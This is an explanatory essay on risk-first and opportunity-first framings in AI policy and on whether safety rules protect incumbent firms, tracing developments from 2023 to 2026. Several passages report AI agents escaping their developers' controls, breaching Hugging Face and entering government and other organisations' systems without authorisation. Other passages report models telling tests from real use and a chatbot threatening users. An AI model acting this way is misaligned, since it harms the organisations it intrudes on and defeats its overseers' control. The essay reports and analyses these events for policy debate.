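# Risk and opportunity framings in AI policy, and whether safety rules protect incumbents

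## The two framings and their history in AI policy since 2023

Since 2023, governments, companies and campaigners have argued over whether policy on artificial intelligence (AI) should start from the harm the technology could do or the good it could bring. A second dispute is over whether safety rules protect the companies already in the lead and shut out start-ups and developing countries, as many people who start from the benefits say. Both disputes have continued through a series of international summits and, by September 2026, a voluntary safety accord that six technology executives signed with President Donald Trump at the White House.

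### The terms of the argument

Framing an issue means stressing some aspects of it over others, which influences what people consider when they judge it. Risk framing presents AI policy mainly as a way to prevent harm, while opportunity framing presents it mainly as a way to gain AI's benefits, with delay as the main danger.

Suppose a legislature is debating a law that would require developers to test their most capable models before release. A speaker using the risk framing might say that without the test, a model that can help someone make a pathogen could reach the public. A speaker using the opportunity framing might say that the test would delay, by months, a model that can help doctors find a cure. Both claims may be true, but a listener who has heard only one will have either pathogens or patients in mind during the vote.

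A government's choice of framing makes some policies more likely, but one cannot tell from the framing alone what a policy requires. For example, one can argue for mandatory independent testing on opportunity grounds, because hospitals may adopt a product sooner if it has been tested. One can also argue against it on risk grounds, because a rule that slows American companies might leave the lead to China.

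Opponents of the risk framing often call it "fear-based". The label is contested because it describes the speaker's state of mind without addressing the speaker's claim. It also implies that the fear is larger than the danger, which is the point in dispute. Someone who asks for tests because models have broken into outside computer systems would call that a response to evidence. Those who use the label can reply that the gravest warnings concern events that have not happened, and that vivid talk of catastrophe may push lawmakers into rules they would otherwise reject. Arguments for faster development also appeal to fear, in their case the fear of losing. In September 2026 Trump described AI as a race with China that would have a winner, a loser and no second place, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

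In the dispute over who gains from safety rules, an incumbent is a company already established in a market, usually a leading AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a large technology firm such as Google or Meta. An entrant is a company trying to enter a market or grow into a rival of the incumbents.

A frontier developer trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Each law defines this category differently, often by the amount of computation used in training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify the model. Such models matter to the dispute because an entrant can build on one without paying to train its own, and because the developer cannot recall the copies if they prove dangerous.

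### From the 2023 letters to Seoul

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. The statement included no specific policy proposals, but by signing it the heads of the leading developers publicly warned that their own work could end in catastrophe. Sceptics have asked ever since what they stood to gain from the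 warning.

The British government held the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, describes even this early declaration as centred on both AI safety and equitable access. Around the time of the summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body to test advanced models and study their dangers.

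South Korea and Britain hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Its title no longer included the word "safety", and the leaders attending named innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. The safety commitments nevertheless grew more specific. Sixteen companies voluntarily promised to publish frameworks defining what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The signatories included Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada and Zhipu of China, all much smaller than the leading American companies, so incumbents were not the only companies willing to sign a safety pledge in 2024.

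### Paris and the renamed institutes

France held the next summit in February 2025, with India as co-host, and called it the AI Action Summit. According to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), President Emmanuel Macron sought to promote an optimistic vision focused on innovation, investment, sustainability and wide access. Macron had thus already begun to shift the emphasis toward opportunity when US Vice President JD Vance pushed further in that direction in his speech on 11 February.

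Vance went much further. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, noting that safety had been the conference's title a couple of years earlier. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). "Hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, he said (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He compared the moment to the invention of the steam engine and warned that the new industrial revolution would never arrive if overregulation kept innovators from taking risks (Los Angeles Times, 2025, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*).

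Vance also said that restricting AI's development now would "unfairly benefit incumbents in the space" and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations, as Nextgov reported in *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025). Favouring incumbents and slowing the technology are separate harms, because a rule could slow the whole industry without changing which companies lead it, or burden small companies while hardly slowing the leaders. Elsewhere in the speech, he advised governments to be wary when a massive incumbent asks them for safety regulation, and to ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. At least one incumbent was not asking for more rules that week. When pressed on regulation during the summit, Altman said that Europeans did not have to regulate more.

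More than 60 nations, including China, signed the summit's statement. The United States did not, nor did Britain, which had started the summit series. The statement the United States refused to sign covered much more than safety rules. Its signatories pledged to make AI safe and trustworthy, but also to widen access to it, narrow digital divides, and protect human rights and linguistic diversity, as the Los Angeles Times noted.

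European leaders had also shifted somewhat. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, defended the EU's AI Act by arguing that AI needs people's confidence, but she also promised to cut red tape and announced that a European investment initiative had reached €200 billion. Advocates of light regulation saw Vance's speech as a turning point. R Street, an American free-market think tank, welcomed it in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of European-style precaution and a case for "permissionless" innovation, in which companies may build without first asking a regulator.

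Three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said the institute would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime and would not address bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its own safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as an end to censorship and regulation imposed under the guise of national security.

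Both bodies kept testing models for dangerous abilities, including hacking and helping with biological or chemical weapons, so the framing changed more than the work did. "Safety" had become a politically awkward word, and officials who wanted to keep examining the same dangers could do so by calling the work "security".

### New Delhi and the summer of 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where developing countries sought a larger share in the technology. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations signed its declaration, according to the Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The signatories agreed only to voluntary initiatives, such as pooling research capabilities, and made no concrete commitments. They called secure and trustworthy AI the foundation for trust and for the largest social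 and economic benefits, so the text still includes safety, but as a means of getting those benefits.

This time the United States signed, most likely because the text had moved towards the American position. MeriTalk wrote that the declaration, unlike the one from Bletchley, stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy that enables innovation, which matched the Trump administration's views. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in New Delhi that he favoured regulation sector by sector. In *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House described the administration's message as equipping allies with American technology and rejecting global governance of AI.

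Even so, the administration had begun to address AI's dangers before the summer's incidents. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a refusal to "stifle" innovation through burdensome regulation, but then states that advanced AI brings new national security considerations that agencies must handle together. The order led to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier systems, which officials kept confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of policy advocates thanked Trump for his efforts to advance AI and asked him to publish the framework. By then, the administration had adopted government review of new models as its own policy, which few people would have expected from Vance's Paris speech.

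Both framings continued internationally. Brookings's *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General called for a worldwide system of governance at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva in July. Two months later, at a meeting in North Carolina, members of the G20 group of large economies issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which frames AI purely as an opportunity. It begins with a new era of industry, higher productivity and revitalised factory floors.

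A run of failures at AI companies put safety back at the centre of American politics. In July autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI escaped their constraints and breached Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. In September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had tried to get into an Australian government site, and then that they had accessed the websites of three US federal agencies. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) connects these disclosures with a souring mood in Washington, where lawmakers were already under pressure to curb or slow AI from voters worried about jobs and social upheaval. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta also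 disclosed an incident.

Before these events, an advocate of the opportunity framing could describe a model escaping its developer's control as speculation. By the end of September, developers themselves had reported several such cases, though none was nearly as severe as the catastrophes in the 2023 letters. On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns. The executives met Trump at the White House the next day.

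### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord of 29 September 2026 takes its name from Trump's preferred term for the whole technology. "Super intelligence" there means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) pointed out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, and carries none of its usual sense of a machine far more able than any human. Trump signed, and so did Amodei for Anthropic, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. No start-up signed. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

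1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator, who makes the same assessment from outside the company.
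4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the teams and the auditors and sees that the company puts faults right.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, but the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the executives for policing themselves. He also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the signatories allowed that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" but did not say when or how.

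This is a document about risk, but the message around it is optimistic. The hazards it covers are close to those that the renamed institutes test for, and its language on hacking follows directly from the summer's incidents. Its opening, quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), refers to building "a positive future", and the signatories give customers' and the public's trust as a reason for developing AI safely. Huang likewise told reporters that "safety is how trust is earned." Earlier that day, Trump had promised never to stifle a technology that he expects to outdo the industrial revolution, and had refused to support calls for guardrails. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

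The combination allowed people who disagree about most other things to sign or praise the same accord. Amodei, who has proposed deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, called it "a start". David Sacks, a Trump adviser and an adversary of Anthropic, took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

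After the hacking incidents, Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger.

There is good reason to doubt that the accord adds much. Deutscher (2026) noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already followed several of its practices, and that OpenAI already had an internal mechanism for keeping its model off the internet when the model bypassed it and breached Hugging Face. Any added effect will probably have to come from the outside auditors and the board committees. The accord's four layers also do not set a level of risk at which development must stop, which companies had promised in Seoul two years earlier.

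The accord's origins matter to the argument about incumbents, as do its contents. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea grew out of a conversation involving Zuckerberg, who began thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before. The head of a large incumbent thus helped design commitments that Congress may one day turn into law for all companies, including new entrants. A critic could base three different accusations on this.

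### Three claims about incumbents

The claim about motive is that companies warn of danger for their own benefit, perhaps because the warnings make their products look powerful. The claim about lobbying is that companies try to shape rules for their own benefit, whatever they say in public. The claim about effect is that the rules protect incumbents, whether or not anyone intended it. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. A chief executive may sincerely fear the danger and still support a law that only a large company can afford to obey, and a company that lobbies for an advantage may fail to get it.

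## The case for putting opportunity first

People who put opportunity first are mainly arguing about a default: what companies may do while nobody yet knows how a new technology will turn out. They want companies to be free to build and release AI systems unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. Few of them set the argument out step by step, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI's benefits will be very large.
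2. Rules that lawmakers write before harms appear delay those benefits.
3. People can correct most harms once they see them.
4. Rivals, above all China, will not wait.
5. Policy should therefore permit AI by default and restrict it only for a specific reason.

The argument depends heavily on the third premise, because a government loses little by waiting to see whether a harm happens when people can undo it. When they can't, the other premises have to justify the risk of waiting on their own.

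### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, has long defended putting opportunity first under the name "permissionless innovation". In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he described it as freedom applied to technology and contrasted it with the precautionary principle, which he called the "mother, may I" approach. Under a strict version of that principle, a developer must show that a product is safe before selling it. The institute's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* likens the precautionary principle to presuming a new algorithm guilty until proven innocent, and permissionless innovation to presuming it innocent until proven guilty.

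Suppose a start-up has written a tutoring program for schoolchildren. Under a precautionary rule, it would first have to convince a regulator that the program teaches accurately and protects pupils' data. Under permissionless innovation, it could launch at once, but the laws on privacy, consumer protection and faulty products would apply from the first day. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe government's remaining role as enforcing existing law and encouraging industry to regulate itself through "soft law", meaning non-binding guidance and standards.

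The best reason for this default is that officials who write rules early have to guess which products will matter and how they will fail, and they often guess badly. Winter and Bullock note that forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade, and they expect AI to be even harder to regulate well than earlier technologies. This uncertainty is a strong argument against detailed rules for products that do not exist yet, but it should also make people less sure that the harms will be small.

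The comparison with a trial is weaker. Courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is thought worse than freeing a guilty one. Whether blocking a good product is worse than releasing a bad one depends on the product, and most countries already require proof of safety for medicines and airliners.

### The cost of delay

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, stated the first two premises most forcefully in two 2023 essays. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which he published in June on his firm a16z's website, he argued that human intelligence improves almost everything people care about, from health to income, and that AI should improve all of those things further by adding to that intelligence. He called developing and spreading AI a moral obligation.

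In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October, Andreessen (2023) argued that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" because AI could prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes and pandemics. He called the deaths caused by slowing AI a form of murder.

Suppose an AI system for cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year. A rule that kept it off the roads for two years would lead to 20,000 preventable deaths, even if the regulator then approved the system unchanged. The victims of delay are hard to see. Someone injured by a faulty product can sue and appear on the news, while the family of someone who died waiting for a better product seldom knows it was on the way. Officials therefore get blamed for approving harmful products but rarely for delaying useful ones, which gives them a reason to delay. Economists have made this argument about drug approval for decades, and one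 can accept it without being especially optimistic about AI.

Andreessen added that the public would bear most of the loss. He cited the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else. But that figure is an average over past technologies, most of which faced competition. Andreessen assumed that AI companies would have to compete in a free market. If a few companies came to control AI, they could keep a larger share.

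His claim that any slowing leads to deaths is too broad. Delaying an image generator causes few deaths, if any, and a rule for the largest general-purpose models need not hold back a specialised medical tool. A delay can also be justified if it makes a large enough disaster less likely, so a complete calculation also needs an estimate of that risk.

### Two ideas called abundance

In AI policy, "abundance" is the promise that AI will make goods, services and knowledge cheap and plentiful. Andreessen measures it by falling prices. When the price of something falls, its buyers have money left over to spend on other things, and companies hire people to meet the new demand. In his account, cheap intelligence and cheap energy would push prices down until physical goods cost as little as pencils.

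The heads of AI companies have made similar promises. Altman has written that intelligence "too cheap to meter" is within reach, and Musk has predicted a "universal high income". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

In their 2025 book *Abundance*, the American journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that the United States has chosen its shortages of housing, clean energy and public transport. Zoning laws, environmental reviews and consultations let objectors stop projects that need no new technology, such as blocks of flats, which builders have known how to put up for well over a century. Klein and Thompson also want a more capable government. They admire Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that helped pay for Covid-19 vaccines and removed obstacles to them.

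The two ideas overlap. Andreessen, Klein and Thompson all think that well-meant rules stop things from being built, and that this loss is easy to miss. In his June essay, Andreessen blamed inequality on housing, education and health care, the sectors where he thought government did most to keep out new technology. AI companies also need new power stations and grid connections, which the permitting reforms in *Abundance* would make easier to build. Klein and Thompson open their book by imagining a future in which AI has shortened the working week and the public shares in the profits.

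Even so, their argument does little to support the case against AI safety rules. People know roughly what can go wrong with a block of flats, and the damage stays near the building. A person can want faster planning permission and still want tests for an AI model that might help someone make a weapon. Klein wrote in 2023 that either society must adapt faster to AI or governments must agree to slow it down.

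Cheap intelligence also would not by itself end the shortages that he and Thompson describe. An AI system could design a building for almost nothing, but the builder would still need land and a permit. If other prices fell, people could bid more for homes where they most want to live, and those homes might become more expensive.

### The American and British plans

Both governments turned the argument into policy in 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, begins with a race for global dominance that the country must win. The prize would be an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at the same time. Its authors considered AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". They recommended that agencies:

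- ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back, and revise or repeal those that do so unnecessarily;
- take a state's AI laws into account when awarding AI-related funds;
- review past investigations by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, for legal theories that unduly burden AI;
- help start-ups and academics get computing power, and encourage open-weight models, which start-ups can use without depending on a single supplier.

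The plan also proposed exempting many data centres from environmental review and opening federal land to them, much as Klein and Thompson would like for housing and power lines.

Six months earlier, Britain had published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), written by Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who had helped the previous government organise the Bletchley summit. Ministers accepted all 50 of his recommendations, according to Osborne Clarke's *The UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Clifford asked government to be "on the side of innovators". He suggested that regulators report every year on how they had helped AI-driven growth. If that failed, he suggested, a central body could license trials that override a sector's rules and take on liability for those trials.

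Clifford called his strategy an "asymmetric bet". If AI progress slowed, Britain would still gain from the computers and skills it had paid for, but if progress continued and Britain had not invested, other countries would make the important decisions. This is a good argument for public investment. It does not settle how much safety regulation to have, because the downside he considers is wasted money, and relaxing a safety rule might have a different and larger downside.

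Clifford was also much less attached to free markets than Andreessen. He wanted the state to create "national champions" and took Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s as models. Both men framed AI policy around opportunity, but they disagreed about how far government should direct the industry.

The White House kept emphasising opportunity in 2026, even as AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. On 13 September Trump told reporters that unnamed "negative forces" were raising dangers that "won't happen", though he acknowledged a need for some regulation (Superville and Tang, 2026, in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Later that month Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry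 accord*). The same day, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an "era of super intelligence" and an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". But Trump's new AI task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to Curi (2026, in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*).

Several of the people who make this case have money in AI. Andreessen's firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to Time. David Sacks, who signed the introduction to the American plan, is a venture capitalist, and Clifford co-founded a company that invests in start-ups. Andreessen was open about his interest and ended his June essay by saying that he and his firm are thrilled to back AI's builders. But in the same essay he told readers to discount safety researchers' warnings because the researchers earn a living from them. By that standard readers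 should discount his optimism too, but it is better to check what each side claims.

### Which benefits have rules delayed?

Advocates have examples of delay, mostly from Europe. The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected several in late 2024 in *Innovation Can't Win*. Apple had postponed AI features in the European Union because of regulatory uncertainty, and Meta had withheld the versions of its Llama 3 model that can interpret images. The second case is more serious because Llama is an open-weight model. European start-ups lost the chance to build on those versions, and their customers lost any benefits that would have followed.

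Neither delay came from a rule about catastrophic risk. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest technology companies. Most of the delayed features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about half a year after their American release. Meta's delay concerned privacy law. These cases support the claim that legal uncertainty delays products, but they are poor evidence against testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

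The evidence against safety rules in particular is weaker. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership* (The National Interest) that the safety movement was already "actively preventing" AI's benefits. He pointed to the new safety institutes and President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, but named no product that either had delayed. The Batch's other leading example, the California bill SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models liable for certain harms, but it did not delay any products because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

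Advocates can answer that the most important delays go unrecorded, because a founder who gives up on a product after reading a law does not announce it. Thierer told Congress that American developers risked being squeezed between strict European rules and a growing number of state laws. That pressure could do much of its damage before any regulator brought a case. This is a fair point, but unrecorded losses are very hard to measure, and they could be enormous or close to nothing.

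The two government plans also suggest that too few rules can slow AI down. America's AI Action Plan said that slow adoption limited AI's benefits more than a shortage of models did. In critical sectors such as health care, it attributed slow adoption to complex regulation, but also to distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". Clifford likewise wrote that clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest. He estimated that adopting AI could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030. Much of that gain depends on cautious institutions such as hospitals, which may be more willing to buy a tested product.

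### Will rivals wait?

Andreessen called a Chinese victory in AI the greatest risk, because he expected China's government to use the technology to control populations at home and abroad. After Vance's speech, R Street similarly argued that autocratic governments would fill the gap if heavy regulation weakened Western companies. On this view, a country that slows down alone gives up influence over the technology without making the world safer.

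This is a serious objection to rules that would make an American developer lose its lead, but it has less force against rules that put little burden on developers. A test that takes two weeks matters little to a company that is months ahead, and a law on how landlords may use AI to choose tenants hardly affects the race with China. China also regulates its own developers. As The Batch noted, it requires companies to label AI-generated content and disclose their algorithms and training data to the government. Much of this regulation serves political control, but Chinese companies still have to comply while they compete.

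### Harms that people cannot reverse

A harm can be corrected afterwards only if someone notices it, traces its cause and can stop it, and if the victims are alive to receive compensation. Bad tax advice from a chatbot usually meets these conditions, as do most of the harms that ordinary AI products cause, so the third premise is sound for such products. But a pathogen made with a model's help would keep spreading after the developer switched the model off, and if the model was open-weight, the developer could not switch it off at all.

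Andreessen agreed that AI would help people do bad things, but argued that governments can already prosecute hacking, terrorism and making bioweapons, and that defenders can use AI too. Prosecution does little against an attacker who does not expect to survive. Defensive AI works better for software, where a company can sometimes release a fix within days, than for disease, where a vaccine has to be manufactured and delivered to billions of people.

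He dismissed the idea that AI might escape human control as a "category error", since a program has no more desires than a toaster. He also asked what evidence would count against the people who feared it, which was a reasonable challenge in 2023. Since then, developers and government institutes have tested models for dangerous abilities, and in July 2026 OpenAI's systems got past the company's controls and breached Hugging Face. These systems did what OpenAI had tried to prevent, whether or not a machine can want anything. The breach was limited and OpenAI survived it, so an advocate can fairly cite it as a harm that people noticed and could correct, but it is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do.

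Many advocates accept that some dangers call for action in advance. Thierer (2022) wrote that many concerns about AI deserve "appropriate governance steps", but that the public has an equally strong interest in making the technology widely available. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he makes an exception to permissionless innovation for a "concrete, near-term threat". For a harm that has never happened, however, convincing evidence may arrive only with the first disaster.

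The American plan contains safety measures too. The text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and recommends research on how to understand and control them, better ways of testing models, and preparations for AI failures. Clifford asked his government to keep funding the AI Safety Institute and to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models. Most of these measures fund research and testing, and leave developers free to release what they like.

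*The Batch* would regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. Dean Ball, who was the American plan's main staff drafter according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, shares the worry about heavy regulation. But his *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that rules on uses can easily become onerous themselves, and that even good ones would not be enough. He thinks new dangers are most likely to appear first in frontier models, and he expects the cost of a given ability to fall about tenfold within a year, so a dangerous ability seen at a few companies would soon be widely available.

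Ball proposes that government license private bodies to certify frontier developers. A developer that met the body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Joining would be voluntary, and several bodies would compete, so that no single regulator's mistakes would bind the whole industry. But a reckless developer would have a reason to join only if it feared being sued.

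## The case for putting risk first

People who put risk first worry mainly about the few harms that nobody can undo, such as an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and power stations, or AI systems that permanently escape their developers' control. Nobody can learn to prevent them by trial and error if the first error kills millions of people. Competition also gives companies a reason to hurry, and proof of the danger may come only with the disaster. They conclude that, for the most capable models, governments should act on warnings, and developers should have to show that a system is acceptably safe before releasing it, or even before training it.

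### Acting on a warning

After the Bletchley summit, governments commissioned a regular scientific review of advanced AI's capabilities and risks. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma": AI's capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations, so its findings can support the premises of the risk-first argument but not its conclusion.

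The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These companies acted on a possibility, as the risk-first argument recommends. The report also says that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. This makes a clean test result weaker evidence of safety. It counts against waiting for tests to reveal a problem, but also against mandatory testing, which people who put risk first propose most often.

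Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the review, has gone much further when speaking for himself. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he asked that developers convince independent experts that neither training nor deploying a system would be dangerous. He would license frontier AI as governments license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and would require liability insurance. Bengio works at the Université de Montréal and at LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. He has no stake in a leading AI company.

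The comparison with medicine and aviation has a weakness. Regulators know a great deal about how aircraft fail, and a drug trial can measure how often a drug harms patients, but no equivalent test exists for a frontier model. Bengio himself said that the companies have no convincing technical solution to the risks. If regulators applied his standard strictly, they might have to forbid the most advanced systems for some years.

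### Why competition rewards haste

Suppose two companies are about to finish similar models, and a thorough safety check takes three months. If only one does the check, the other spends those months winning its customers. Each company may therefore skip the check, even though both would prefer that everyone did it. If a rule requires both to do the check, neither loses customers to the other by being careful.

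Amodei makes this argument as the head of one of the competing companies. He wrote in November that even if Anthropic and most of its rivals behaved safely, a single company that did not would put the public at risk, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Bengio told the Security Council that the companies themselves chose to race and could slow down if they wanted to, but that nobody should count on it. Both men therefore call for binding rules.

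Competition can also reward companies for being careful. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic is a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, attracts staff and customers by doing so, and pushes its rivals to copy it. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into both the race to the top and the race to develop AI faster, and that even the safest company's practices are "woefully inadequate".

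### Demands for evidence in earlier disputes

Opponents of early rules often ask for better evidence first. Newsom called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, argued that lawmakers should keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds beyond those of other computer systems.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares requests for more evidence before regulating AI with disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. It argues that in each dispute, industry promoted biased science and insisted that nobody yet knew enough to act. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, a critic of climate policy, called the science too uncertain to justify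 drastic action. The paper prints both statements next to a 2024 letter from members of Congress about SB 1047 and invites readers to guess which is which.

The resemblance shows that an industry can misuse a request for evidence, but the request may still be reasonable. All four dangers turned out to be real, so we can't tell from these cases how often a demand for evidence has prevented a pointless rule. Tobacco is a particularly poor match for AI, because by 1965 researchers had already linked smoking to lung cancer in large groups of patients, whereas nobody has yet observed an AI catastrophe. The ozone layer is a closer match, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led others to look for it.

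Casper and colleagues make the better argument that waiting does not by itself produce evidence. Developers hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, and the company never published a report explaining why. Lawyers advise firms against writing down the dangers of their products, because a plaintiff could use the document in court.

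They therefore distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process regulation limits how they do it, as a nutrition labeling law does. They argue that ignorance about AI's risks can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to introduce process regulation now. They list 15 process measures, including registering frontier models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one.

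Requiring incident reports addresses much of the worry that officials guess badly about new technology, because officials can require a report without predicting which harm will occur. Supporters consider the burden light, partly because the leading developers had already promised to do many of the things required, but those promises are weaker evidence about the burden on smaller companies. A report also doesn't prevent a catastrophe unless someone has the power to act on it.

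### Amodei's plan for pacing

Anthropic's position moved from disclosure towards binding limits. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 he had feared that detailed laws would miss the real dangers. The company had seen this happen with its voluntary safety policy, where he thought following a fixed list of requirements could easily mean spending 95% of the effort on things that hardly mattered. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to publish their safety procedures and report incidents. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

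In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece 2026). According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories asked for government support for an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei signed, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also lists Dean Ball, who had drafted much of the American plan, as a signatory.

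Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the slowdown itself. One reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. He thought this had drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer. The other was the breach of Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He acknowledged that the breach did little damage, but feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet by hijacking its computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's forecast, and the breach alone is not enough to confirm it.

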